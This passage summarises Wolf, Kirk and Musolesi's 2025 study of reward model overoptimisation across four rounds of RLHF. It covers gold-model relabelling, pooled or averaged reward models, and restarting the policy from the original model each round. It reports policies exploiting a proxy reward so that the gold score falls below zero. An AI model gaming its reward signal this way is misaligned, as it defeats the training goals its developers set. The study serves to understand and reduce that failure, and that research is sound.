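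In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a new reward model and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it. In the first round, heavy optimisation pushed the gold score below zero. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even when the policy had moved far from the starting model, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score had narrowed.

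Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. With small reward models, averaging the old and new models' scores did no better than using the newest model alone. With models about twice as large, taking the average or the minimum of the scores worked nearly as well as pooling the labels. Old evaluators can therefore still be useful in a mixture, as long as some members have learned from the new outputs.

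The policy also needs to restart from the original model each round, which gave Wolf and colleagues their most reliable results. When they continued from the previous round's policy, it could not recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a better reward model.

The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. The experiment used the gold model both to label answers and to measure success, so it could not detect errors in the labels.
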